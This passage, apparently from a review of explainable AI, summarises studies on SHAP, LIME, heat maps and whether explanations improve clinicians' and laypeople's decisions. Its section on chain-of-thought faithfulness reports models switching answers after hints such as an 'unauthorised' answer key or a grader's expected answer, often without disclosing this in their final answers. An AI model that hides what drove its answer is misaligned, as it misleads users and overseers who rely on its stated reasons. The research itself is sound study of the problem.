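An operator should not use a method that clearly fails this test to check a model's reasoning. Passing is weaker evidence, because a map can change when the weights change and still misrepresent what the trained model does.

### Small changes and conflicting answers

A useful explanation should also stay much the same when nothing important has changed. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a model to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. He then kept the model fixed and rounded people's ages into groups before the model received them, a routine step in preparing data. For 120 people, he compared the SHAP and LIME credits for age with and without the rounding.

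The predicted class changed for between 0.8% and 5.8% of people, depending on the grouping. But for between 45% and 94% of people, SHAP's credit for age had a large change while the predicted class stayed the same. Patel counted a change as large if it exceeded nearly all of the variation from running SHAP again. LIME's credits for age usually changed no more than they did between repeated runs on identical data, mainly because those runs differed so much. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

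This doesn't prove that SHAP was wrong. In one grouping, the model received an age of 67 for everyone between 44 and 90, and SHAP's credits for a 45-year-old should change if the model treats her as 67. Patel shows that SHAP was in effect explaining a different input. The ranking of the inputs by importance hardly changed, so an operator can rely more on the ranking than on the exact credits.

Stability does not show that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation that never changed would be perfectly stable. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion* (2026), the method with the best deletion results was not the most stable, and insertion scores gave a third ranking of the methods.

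Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. This can happen without an error, as in the fever example, where SHAP gives 30 and 20 points and LIME could give 40 and 30. Heat maps can differ more visibly. For an eye scan in *qZACH-ViT*, some methods coloured a narrow region near the bottom, while others coloured much of the image.

Even a single method can produce different explanations for models that perform about equally well. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a study that trained three networks to grade Alzheimer's disease from brain scans. Each was more than 82% accurate, but the explanation method LIME marked partly different brain areas for each. All three explanations could be faithful, because the networks may rely on different signs. One network's explanation is therefore not enough evidence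 for a doctor to conclude which brain areas the disease affects.

If two explanations conflict, the operator can often find out which is right by changing the input and running the model again. If one method attributes the output to the fever and another to the cough, the operator can remove each in turn and see how the output changes. This takes a few seconds with a list of facts but is harder with an image, for the reasons Poolpol and colleagues found.

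### What clinicians prefer

Hospitals may want to let their staff choose the type of explanation. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) showed each of 10 clinicians in Pavia 10 COVID-19 cases, with a model's prediction of whether the patient needed to be in hospital and three explanations of that prediction. The explanations were SHAP credits, an if-then rule from a tool called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, which is a diagram of how the inputs and the outcome depend on each other. The clinicians rated how understandable each explanation was and whether it helped them decide, then chose the most suitable one.

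SHAP was the favourite overall, chosen by specialists in infectious diseases in 72% of cases. Emergency doctors chose it in 44% and the rules in 36%, and one of them said the rules resembled the flowcharts in his head. The Bayesian network came last. It was the only one of the three that was itself a readable model and needed no separate procedure to explain it, but the two clinicians who talked through their decisions often skipped it. They spent an average of 17 seconds on SHAP and more than 30 on the rules.

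The clinicians also agreed with 86% of the predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones (36 of every 50). The two clinicians who described themselves as sceptical of AI agreed with 90% of the predictions.

The explanations may not be why clinicians accepted the wrong predictions. The study had no group without explanations, and clinicians gave their verdict only after seeing all three, so we can't tell which one persuaded them, if any did. The wrong predictions always came after the right ones, which may have built up trust, and many of the wrong ones seem to have been borderline cases. But the study does show that people can rate an explanation as easy to read and helpful and still accept most of the wrong advice they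 get. To find out whether an explanation helps, a hospital has to compare decisions made with and without it. Preference is a reasonable way to choose only between explanations that have been shown to help in such a comparison.

### Whether to keep explaining

Afroogh and colleagues argue that the field should stop trying to win users' trust with post-hoc explanations of complex models. They don't object to readable models, and they accept that post-hoc explanation tools help developers find faults. Their central argument is that an accurate account of a large network is too complicated for a user to follow, while an account simple enough to follow has to leave out or misstate what the network does. They add that users mistake statements about the model for statements about the world, and that in one study people trusted empty placebo explanations about as much as real ones.

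Instead, they want qualified experts to test a system's outputs against known facts and outcomes and to certify it for use. They note that doctors have prescribed paracetamol safely for decades without fully understanding how it works.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that a simplified account of a network can still be useful, just as scientists routinely learn from models they know to be false in some respects, provided that users know where the account departs from the network. This condition is hard to meet, because a radiologist looking at a heat map usually doesn't know where it misrepresents the network, whereas a physicist knows when she can ignore friction.

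Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, want to keep the research but change its priorities. They had a language model classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine-learning conferences, and its labels matched their own in 88% of a small sample. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, and 11% included a user study. Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used these methods. About three quarters found them moderately or very helpful, but 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 24% had not tested faithfulness or had assumed it. More respondents chose a method because it was easy to use or popular than because rigorous research supported it.

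The dilemma is a stronger objection to claims that explain a whole decision than to narrow ones. "Without the cough, the model would give this patient 30%" is short, easy to understand and true of the model. But it answers only one question, and Afroogh and colleagues are right that many displays imply much more. They are also right that trust is a poor goal, because a persuasive false explanation would produce it too.

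Their alternative leaves a gap, because a certificate can show the radiologist that a model is right on 88 of 100 scans but not which side to take on the 24 scans where she and the model disagree. Good test results also don't guarantee that people will use a system. Hildt describes a Danish trial in which a program listened to emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to possible cardiac arrests without giving reasons. It detected more arrests than the dispatchers, and faster, but dispatchers who received its alerts did not recognise significantly more arrests than those who didn't. The missing explanations and the many false alarms may have contributed, but nobody studied the reasons.

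Both sides would accept a readable model where one performs well enough, and Moshkovitz and colleagues say so explicitly. So before a hospital buys a complex model with explanations attached, it should find out how much accuracy it would lose with a readable one. If it does need the complex model, it should use the table below to choose a display for a particular question its staff have.

| The operator's question | Explanation | Main failure |
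|---|---|---|
| How likely is this output to be right? | Confidence figure | Misleads if calibration is poor, or poor for this kind of patient |
| Which facts raised or lowered this prediction? | SHAP credits | Change with the baseline, and users mistake them for causes |
| Which facts matter most for cases close to this one? | LIME coefficients | Vary between runs and need not add up to the prediction |
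| Which part of the image affected the label? | Heat map | May reflect outlines in the image, and gives a location without a reason |
| What would have changed the result? | Counterfactual | Changing the input may not change the real outcome, and it is one of many possible changes |
| What happened in cases like this? | Similar past cases | Cases that are alike to the model may differ in ways that matter to the doctor |
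| What rule fits the model's outputs near this case? | If-then rule from a small tree | Can match the output without matching how the model produced it |
| How does the prediction usually change with one input? | Partial dependence plot | The average can hide opposite effects in different patients |
| How does the whole model work? | Readable model | Users may not understand it, and its weights still don't show causes |

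## Whether explanations improve decisions

An explanation can describe the model accurately and answer the radiologist's question without improving her decisions. Experiments from 2018 onwards showed that seeing more of a model's workings does not always help, contrary to what many researchers had expected. Researchers have since tried to establish when explanations do help.

### Seeing the workings of a readable model

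*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested explanations in what should be the easiest case, a model simple enough to read. Online workers estimated the prices of flats on New York's Upper West Side with help from a formula that gave each fact about a flat a fixed weight. Some participants saw the weights, and others saw only the predicted price. The formula used either two facts (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and both versions predicted the same price for almost every flat. A fifth group had no model. All 1,250 participants judged the same flats, so differences between the groups with a model came from how the screen presented it.

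Participants practised on ten flats and learned the real price of each. For each of twelve new flats, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People shown a formula that used only two facts about each flat were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it. But on ordinary flats, their own estimates were no closer to the model's predictions than those of people given an eight-fact formula with its weights hidden, although following the model would have made them more accurate.

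The last two flats were unusual. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it priced a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms very high. Participants who saw the model's weights stayed closer to that price than those who didn't. The researchers had invented this flat, so it had no real price, but people without a model thought it was worth less than the model's price. The other flat, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, was real, and participants who saw the weights estimated its price less accurately than those who didn't. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices divided by ten, gave much the same results.

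Two further experiments suggest that this probably happened because the weights took people's attention away from the flat itself. In one, participants estimated all the prices before they heard about the model, and those who later saw its weights corrected its mistakes better than people who saw the weights in the earlier experiments. In the other, some participants also saw a note pointing out that a flat had an odd layout, which almost eliminated the gap between people who saw the weights and people who didn't. An unplanned later analysis of the first two experiments also fits this explanation, because people who saw all eight weights did worst on ordinary flats. A radiologist who studies a list of SHAP credits may likewise spend less time on the scan.

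### When the model is no better than the person

Other early studies had reported that explanations raised accuracy. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) compared eight of these studies in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* and found that the model alone would have done better than the team in every one. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with the model's advice and explanations, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time. In the study of flat prices, the model's average error was $200,000, compared with $232,000 for people with its help and $331,000 for people without it.

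When a model is that much better, anything that makes people follow it more will raise their accuracy. Suppose that on a yes-or-no question an explanation makes people agree with the model d percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong. If the model is right on a share p of cases, their accuracy changes by

p × d − (1 − p) × d = (2p − 1) × d

When people agree with a model 10 percentage points more often, their accuracy rises by 7.4 points if the model is right 87% of the time and by 2 points if it is right 60% of the time.

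Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the model was about as accurate as the average person. They ran experiments with 1,626 people on three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Some participants saw the model's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the most influential words for reviews and gave a written argument for LSAT questions. Some explanations supported only the model's answer, others also covered its second choice, and an "adaptive" version covered the second choice only when the model was unsure.

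Teams of a person and a model were more accurate than either alone in every condition, including the one with no explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the model's confidence. They often raised accuracy when the model was right and lowered it when the model was wrong, so the net effect was small.

Highlighting words can lead a reader to accept wrong advice. One beer review began with praise and ended with a complaint. If the display highlights only the praise, a reader may stop there and accept "positive". In a pilot with 150 people, highlighting words for both answers made people somewhat less likely to accept wrong advice, but their overall accuracy was lower than with highlights for one answer. The adaptive version did not significantly improve accuracy either.

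### The cost of checking

These results led researchers to suggest that people may accept wrong advice because checking it takes more effort than they think it is worth. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when it makes checking easy. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, using mazes that people solved with advice from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money was at stake.

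Suppose a person values a correct answer at 100 seconds of her effort, a maze takes 60 seconds to solve, and the model is wrong on 20% of mazes. Solving every maze herself would raise her accuracy from 80% to 100%, which is worth 20 seconds per maze to her but takes 60, so she accepts the model's answers. If the model also draws its route, she needs only 5 seconds to see whether the line crosses a wall. She can then check every route and solve only the 20% of mazes where the route fails, which takes 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 seconds on average. This is less than the 20 seconds that the extra accuracy is worth to her, so she checks the routes and catches the errors.

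If a maze takes only 10 seconds to solve, she will solve it herself with or without the drawing. The drawing may save her time, but it won't help her catch more errors. In general, the explanation changes her decisions when

c + e × s < e × v < s

where c is the time to check, s the time to solve, e the model's error rate and v the value of a correct answer. In the example, 17 is less than 20, and 20 is less than 60.

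The condition becomes harder to meet as models improve. If the model were wrong on just 2% of mazes, checking a route would be worthwhile only if it took her less than 0.8 seconds. If the stakes are very high, as with a possible cancer, e × v may exceed s, and she should read the scan herself whatever the model shows her.

The example assumes that she never makes a mistake when she checks or solves, which isn't true of a radiologist. An explanation can also help by pointing to something she missed. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), experts doing a manufacturing task with heat maps had a median error rate one fifth that of participants who got AI advice without heat maps. The account predicts this result if a heat map leads an expert to a spot she can judge at a glance.

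Fok and Weld (2024) apply similar reasoning to the wider literature in *In Search of Verifiability* and argue that explanations rarely produce synergy because they rarely help people verify the answer. For example, the weights in the flat-price formula show how the model reached its price, but a buyer who doesn't know what a third bathroom is worth can't use them to check the price. The highlighted words in a review are little help either, because people have to read the rest of the review to find out whether the highlights misrepresent it.

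### What the pooled studies show

Two meta-analyses have each compared explained advice with unexplained advice and with no advice. The table gives Hedges' g with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Schemmer (2022) | Haag (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Explained advice against no advice | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| Explained advice against unexplained advice | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

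*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had only 999 observations for the second comparison. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) had 7,706 participants, enough to distinguish a small benefit from zero. If participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the benefit Haag estimated is about 1 point. Nearly all of the gain over working alone therefore came from the advice rather than the explanations.

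Even that 1 point may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias from problems such as unclear randomisation or the exclusion of participants after the experiment. The effect was 0.05 in studies with low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns and 0.28 in those with high risk. Without the high-risk studies, the overall estimate fell to 0.07, with an interval that includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). The effect was 0.11 for explanations that used feature attributions, 0.07 for those that showed similar past cases and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

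Schemmer and colleagues' analysis counted a confidence figure as an explanation, while Haag's counted advice with a confidence figure as unexplained. Haag's comparison is therefore more relevant to an operator choosing between a confidence figure and a heat map, although his unexplained group also includes studies that showed no confidence figure.

Explanations may help in some studies and do harm in others, even though the average effect is near zero. Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new study could lie anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74, a range that includes both serious harm and substantial benefit. Both analyses pooled overall accuracy, so a display that made people follow all advice more often would look helpful whenever the model was usually right.

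### Explanations with outcome feedback

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (revised August 2026), Berger and colleagues looked for conditions that could explain this variation. They found that only ten of the 74 studies Vaccaro and colleagues had pooled gave participants outcome feedback.

Their figures measure synergy, which compares a team with its better member working alone, so they are not comparable with Haag's, which measure the gain over unexplained advice. When participants had explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than their better member (g = −0.31, 95% interval −0.48 to −0.11, from 148 effect sizes). When they had both, teams tended to do better (g = 0.30), but this estimate comes from only 24 effect sizes and its interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no detectable difference.

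A plausible reason for the pattern is that feedback can teach people what an explanation looks like when the model is wrong. After fifty biopsy results, a radiologist might notice that heat maps spread over the whole breast usually come with false alarms, and use that on the next scan. She couldn't learn this without the results.

But no study in the set gave feedback to some participants and not others, so the comparison is between studies that also differ in other ways. Berger and colleagues added the other factors from Vaccaro's analysis to their own, one at a time, and the direction of the result did not change. This makes those factors less likely to explain the result, but differences that nobody recorded still could.

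The individual studies are less encouraging. Only four of the ten combined feedback with explanations. One of them, by Bansal and colleagues, supplied 36 of the 98 effect sizes with feedback, yet its participants gained nothing significant from explanations beyond what the confidence figure gave them. Its teams probably beat both members because the person and the model were equally good, which makes synergy easier. Another of the four, by Alufaisan and colleagues, produced the most negative effect of explanations in the 2022 meta-analysis. Feedback is therefore not enough to make an explanation useful, although it may be necessary for some displays.

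In *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?*, Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) asked 42 people to forecast bike rentals with a readable model, deliberately trained on too little data. Participants practised on sixteen cases with feedback and then forecast new ones without it. Their average error was 99 rentals, compared with 121 for the model. A chat assistant helped them no more than a fixed list of questions and answers. Every participant had feedback and could see the model's workings, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered, or whether people would have beaten such a weak model anyway.

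### Matching the explanation to the task

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* that the best form of support differed between two tasks. The first was a visual puzzle in which people choose the missing panel of a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered each puzzle alone, then saw an AI's answer, then saw an explanation, and could change their answer at each stage. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

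A second experiment with the puzzles split 100 students into five groups. The group without AI scored 24.6%, and the four groups with it scored between 53.5% and 60.5%. Those four groups' scores did not differ significantly, whether students saw only the AI's answer or also saw a written explanation from a language model, a heat map, or the probability of each option.

The results were very different for LSAT questions. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 students ten questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, of which six were right and four were wrong. The table gives percentages for the four groups of 20 students.

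| What students saw | Accepted right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5 | 27.5 | 48.5 |
| Answer and probabilities | 55.0 | 35.0 | 47.0 |
| Answer and expert-written argument | 68.3 | 36.2 | 55.5 |
| Answer and the model's own argument | 89.2 | 47.5 | 72.5 |

Students who read the model's argument accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones than students who saw only its answer, which is what an explanation should achieve. They scored 72.5%, compared with 60% for the model alone. The experiment had no group without AI, so it can't strictly show synergy, but students who saw only the answer did so much worse that people working alone would probably not have reached 72.5%.

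Cohen and colleagues suggest that an argument in words suits a question in words because the reader can compare the two directly. With a visual puzzle, a student has to translate the words back into shapes. This fits the view that explanations help when they make an answer easier to check, but it doesn't explain why the expert-written arguments from Bansal's study, which were also in words, had so much less effect. Perhaps the model's arguments for its wrong answers had visible flaws, but the experiment didn't test this.

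The result is striking and worth repeating, but it is too narrow to rely on because the corrections come from four questions and 20 students per group. The two tasks also used different AI models, explanations and probabilities, so the kind of task may not have caused the difference.

### Showing the parts of a model's advice

Some models combine several kinds of data, such as a scan and a patient's notes, and a designer might show what the model concludes from each. If those conclusions disagree, the person could take this as a warning. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* with 240 people in Germany and Austria, who judged whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable or too high. GPT-5.1 gave an overall verdict on each car and separate verdicts based on the photographs and the specifications. Three car experts supplied the correct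 answers.

Participants saw the overall verdict alone, with the two separate verdicts, with a written explanation, or with both. Each judged 16 cars and got no feedback. The table gives percentages.

| Display | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall verdict | 68 | 44 | 61.8 |
| With separate verdicts | 72 | 36 | 63.1 |
| With explanation | 72 | 40 | 63.9 |
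| With both | 77 | 35 | 66.9 |

Accuracy rose with each addition, but participants became worse at rejecting wrong advice. The full display made them more willing to agree with a model that was right 75% of the time, and every group would have done better by always agreeing with it. An organisation that only wants people to follow a model more accurate than they are can tell them how accurate it is and leave out the explanation.

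Separate verdicts significantly reduced the share of wrong advice that people rejected. Explanations significantly increased the share of right advice that people followed. With explanations, the share of wrong advice rejected also fell, from 40.0% to 37.7%, but that difference could be due to chance. There was no sign that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

Seeing the separate verdicts changed participants' decisions only when the two verdicts on a car agreed. On those cars, participants who saw them followed right advice more often than those who did not (80.0% against 70.8%), but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0% against 37.5%). Agreement was no evidence that the overall verdict was right, because Mishra and colleagues had chosen the cars so that it was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Both separate verdicts also came from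 the same model, which may make the same mistake twice.

In a real system, disagreement might be a useful sign of error. The experiment couldn't show whether people would learn to use that sign, because its design removed the link between disagreement and error, and participants never found out which verdicts were wrong. Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the parts only when they disagree, along with what the disagreement implies about the model's reliability. This seems sensible, but nobody has tested it on these cars.

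### When an explanation is worth showing

The best-supported view is that an explanation helps when it lets a person check an answer with much less effort than working it out. Vasconcelos and colleagues varied that effort directly in maze tasks, and results for heat maps in manufacturing and arguments on the LSAT are consistent with theirs. But maze solutions are unusually easy to check, so a hospital can't assume that the same holds for its own display. It could time its radiologists as they check outputs with and without the explanation.

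There is also good evidence, though from only one task, that an explanation should draw attention to the particular case. In the flat-price experiments, among people who saw the model's weights, a note about an odd layout helped more than the weights did. A comparable note for a radiologist might say that the patient has had surgery on that breast. She could check this at once, and would learn more about the scan from it than from a ranking of the model's inputs.

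The evidence for outcome feedback is weaker because it comes from comparing different studies, and the evidence for matching the explanation to the task comes from a single set of experiments. A hospital could test feedback by giving biopsy results to a random half of the radiologists who see explanations. It would have to allow for delays and for learning much less about the women it doesn't call back for more tests.

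If none of these conditions holds, a confidence figure is a reasonable default. It is quick to read and did as well as explanations in Bansal's experiments. But it has to be well calibrated for the cases at hand. On the LSAT questions, ChatGPT-5 often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, and students who saw its probabilities did no better than those who saw only its answers.

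## Advice from language models and approval of their actions

In Cohen and colleagues' experiment, ChatGPT-5 chose answers to LSAT questions and wrote the arguments that helped students with those questions. A language model can write a readable argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Unlike SHAP credits or a heat map, its written reasons are more of its own output, and they may not describe how it reached the answer. But the model can respond to the user's questions.

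### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. Researchers can add something that influences the answer and check whether the chain of thought mentions it. Young (2026) did this in *Lie to Me* with 498 multiple-choice questions and 12 models that anyone can download.

Young first asked each question without a hint and recorded the model's answer, say B. He then asked again with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, say C. One hint was a statement that a Stanford professor believed the answer was C. If the model's answer changed from B to C, he counted it as influenced by the hint. He also had another model, Claude Sonnet 4, judge whether the chain of thought openly relied on the hint. A sixth hint, which only reordered the options, rarely influenced the answer, so the table covers the five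 written hints.

| What the hint claimed | Answers changed | Reasoning openly relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| Data tags on the question give this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| This answer comes from unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

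Overall, the reasoning relied openly on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. These figures are rough. When Young used keyword rules and a panel of three other models as the judge, the overall rate rose to 82.6%, and the rate for the professor hint rose from 53.9% to 97.3%. Young's rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8%, while an earlier study by Chen and colleagues found 39%, perhaps partly because Young's hints were more explicit. Some answers may also have changed by chance.

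People often read only the final answer. Young searched for words connected with each hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Keyword searches are crude, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a doctor who reads only the final answer will often not learn what influenced it.

Another test is to remove a model's stated reasons and see whether its answer changes. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 medical exam questions and asked each model to name the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then deleted the concepts from the question one at a time and asked again. The answer changed for only 23.3% of the concepts. One question described a newborn with a cleft palate, a small jaw and a heart defect. Deleting the facial features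 didn't change GPT-4o-mini's answer, but deleting the heart defect did.

Bolla and colleagues go too far in treating the concepts that made no difference as decoration, because several facts can support the same answer. If a patient has a fever, a cough and a shadow on a chest X-ray, all three may count towards a diagnosis of pneumonia even though any two would be enough. This could also explain why the concepts mattered less for right answers (21.2%) than for wrong ones (39.8%), since easy cases tend to have many signs that agree. Some of the changed answers may also have had nothing to do with the deleted concept, because models sometimes give a different answer when asked the same question twice. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness neglect this variation.

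The same caution applies to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), which reports the effect of removing single steps from the reasoning of 16 models. In general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, fewer than 18% of the steps were necessary for the answer. In OpenAI's o4-mini, which had extra training in reasoning, 74% to 88% were necessary on five of six tasks, but 24% on the sixth, medical questions.

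A more useful test for someone who has to rely on a model is whether its explanation helps predict what it will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and recorded their answers and explanations. Five other models then predicted the answer for a second patient who differed from the first in one or two facts. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. Mayne and colleagues measured the share of wrong predictions that the explanation removed:

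(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Across the 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of errors. On this measure, a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% removes a third of the errors. Models' explanations of their own answers also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This is the best evidence that written reasons contain information about how a model decides.

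However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue and cited a principle against taking active measures. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve. The predictors were models, so the study doesn't show how much a doctor would learn from the explanations.

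She can run a small version of this test. If a reply attributes a diagnosis to the patient's age, she can change the age and ask again. She should do this in a new conversation, since Young's results suggest that a model's earlier answer can influence the next one.

### Trials with doctors and students

In the first well-known trial of advice from a language model, by Goh and colleagues in 2024, physicians with GPT-4 did hardly better than those without it, although the model alone scored 92%. GPT-4 helped physicians in the 2025 trial on managing patients, but *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that those who used it also took longer.

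Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, searched for studies up to June 2025 and found ten peer-reviewed ones that compared clinicians with and without a language model. They could pool only two on diagnostic accuracy. Clinicians with a model were 1.59 times as likely to be right, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.08 to 32.74, which is too wide to show whether the models helped. Two other results, on combined scores for diagnosis and management, showed a gain of 4.9 points (interval 0.7 to 9.1), but Wang and colleagues estimate that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Models did not clearly save time. They improved the quality of clinical documents, but the factual error rate was still about 26% to 36%.

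Later trials had better results. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians benefited from the model's help whether it gave the first or second opinion. *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* reports a randomised trial in which students with a model's help diagnosed more accurately than either students alone or the model alone. Such synergy is rare in this literature, and it is surprising here because students should have less to add to a good model than specialists do.

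Students may also be less able to resist bad advice. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* that students who had not yet started clinical placements gained most from AI when their own accuracy was lowest, but did not reliably tell when its influence was helpful and when it was harmful.

### Convincing reasons for wrong answers

Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, tested how much harm a misleading explanation can do. They randomly assigned 111 junior medical students to three groups and gave them 25 questions like those in the US medical licensing exam. One group saw no explanations, another saw correct AI-written ones, and the third saw plausible ones that argued for a wrong answer.

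Solan (2026) reported in *Study* that the groups scored 21%, 23% and 9%. In the misled group, 70% of the wrong answers were the ones the explanations supported, compared with 25% in the group without explanations. Both kinds of explanation raised students' average confidence from 1.42 to about 1.9 on a three-point scale. Students who saw misleading explanations were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones.

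Teng and colleagues conclude that the harm from false explanations outweighs the benefit from correct ones, but in practice that depends on how often the model is right. If a correct explanation adds 2 points and a misleading one removes 12, explanations help overall only when at least 86% of them are correct. The questions were also too hard for these students, because 21% is about what they would score by guessing among five options. The trial therefore shows how fluent explanations can affect readers who can't check them, and more experienced readers may react differently.

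In a study of skin diseases by Xu and colleagues, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, explanations from a language model raised laypeople's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong, according to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that laypeople found vague explanations more convincing. The primary care physicians in the study kept their accuracy even when the AI was wrong.

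Adding written explanations to the AI's diagnoses did not make the physicians more accurate. Digital Health Insights reported that their accuracy improved by 17.7% with the diagnosis and an explanation, and by 25.8% with the diagnosis alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The explanations did bring physicians' confidence more in line with whether they were right.

Flawed explanations can influence even experts. *AI Consilium* describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, even though the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

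### Sources, doubts and follow-up questions

Many systems now link their answers to documents the user can open, which should make checking easier. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 physicians in dermatology in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw an answer from the CORA system with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The physicians rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own.

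Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong ones. The table shows what they did when they were right and CORA was wrong, or the reverse.

| | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first | adopted CORA's answer in 93 of 121 (77%) | adopted it in 17 of 50 (34%) |
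| CORA wrong, physician right at first | kept own answer in 8 of 23 (35%) | kept it in 23 of 25 (92%) |

Chanda and colleagues emphasise the 15 cases in which physicians gave up a right answer because a source seemed to support a wrong one. This is a real danger, but the physicians rejected CORA's right answer more often (61 times) than they accepted its wrong answer (17 times). CORA alone would have scored 87.5%, which is higher than the physicians and CORA scored together. In the table's 75 disagreements where no source seemed to support CORA, it was right 50 times, but the physicians mostly overruled it.

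The physicians were right to treat a supporting source as a good sign, because CORA was correct in 121 of the 144 disagreements where its answer had one. But they had no way to spot the other 23. The study can't show that the sources caused the improvement, because no physician saw CORA's answers without them.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked online workers whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. They showed separate groups different parts of an AI fact-checker's output. The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence.

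Workers who saw the model's search results and the passages it had selected, but not its verdict, scored 79.3% when the verdict was right, compared with 71.3% for workers without help. When the verdict was wrong, they did no worse than unassisted workers (64.0% compared with 61.5%). Workers who also saw the model's reasoning and verdicts scored 86% when it was right, but significantly worse than unassisted workers when it was wrong. It may therefore be better to show people evidence without a conclusion, at least on difficult cases.

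Workers who saw a confidence label and figure, such as "low (65%)", alongside the verdict still relied too much on wrong verdicts. Jain and colleagues mention earlier work suggesting that doubts expressed in words may have more effect than numbers. They also tried showing workers one write-up that argued the sentence was accurate and another that argued it wasn't. This avoided over-reliance, but workers did no better than without help, perhaps because they ignored both write-ups.

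Letting people ask questions has had mixed results. Kruschel and colleagues review studies in which people who could question a system in conversation understood a model better and found information faster than people with a fixed display. But He and colleagues (2025) found that conversation can encourage over-reliance, and fluent replies may make people think they understand more than they do. In Kruschel and colleagues' own bike-rental experiment, the chat assistant did no better than fixed answers, though participants could consult it only during practice and made little use of it. Afterwards, participants across both groups correctly answered 48% of questions about how the model worked (chance was 20%) and 33% of questions about where it went wrong (chance was 17%).

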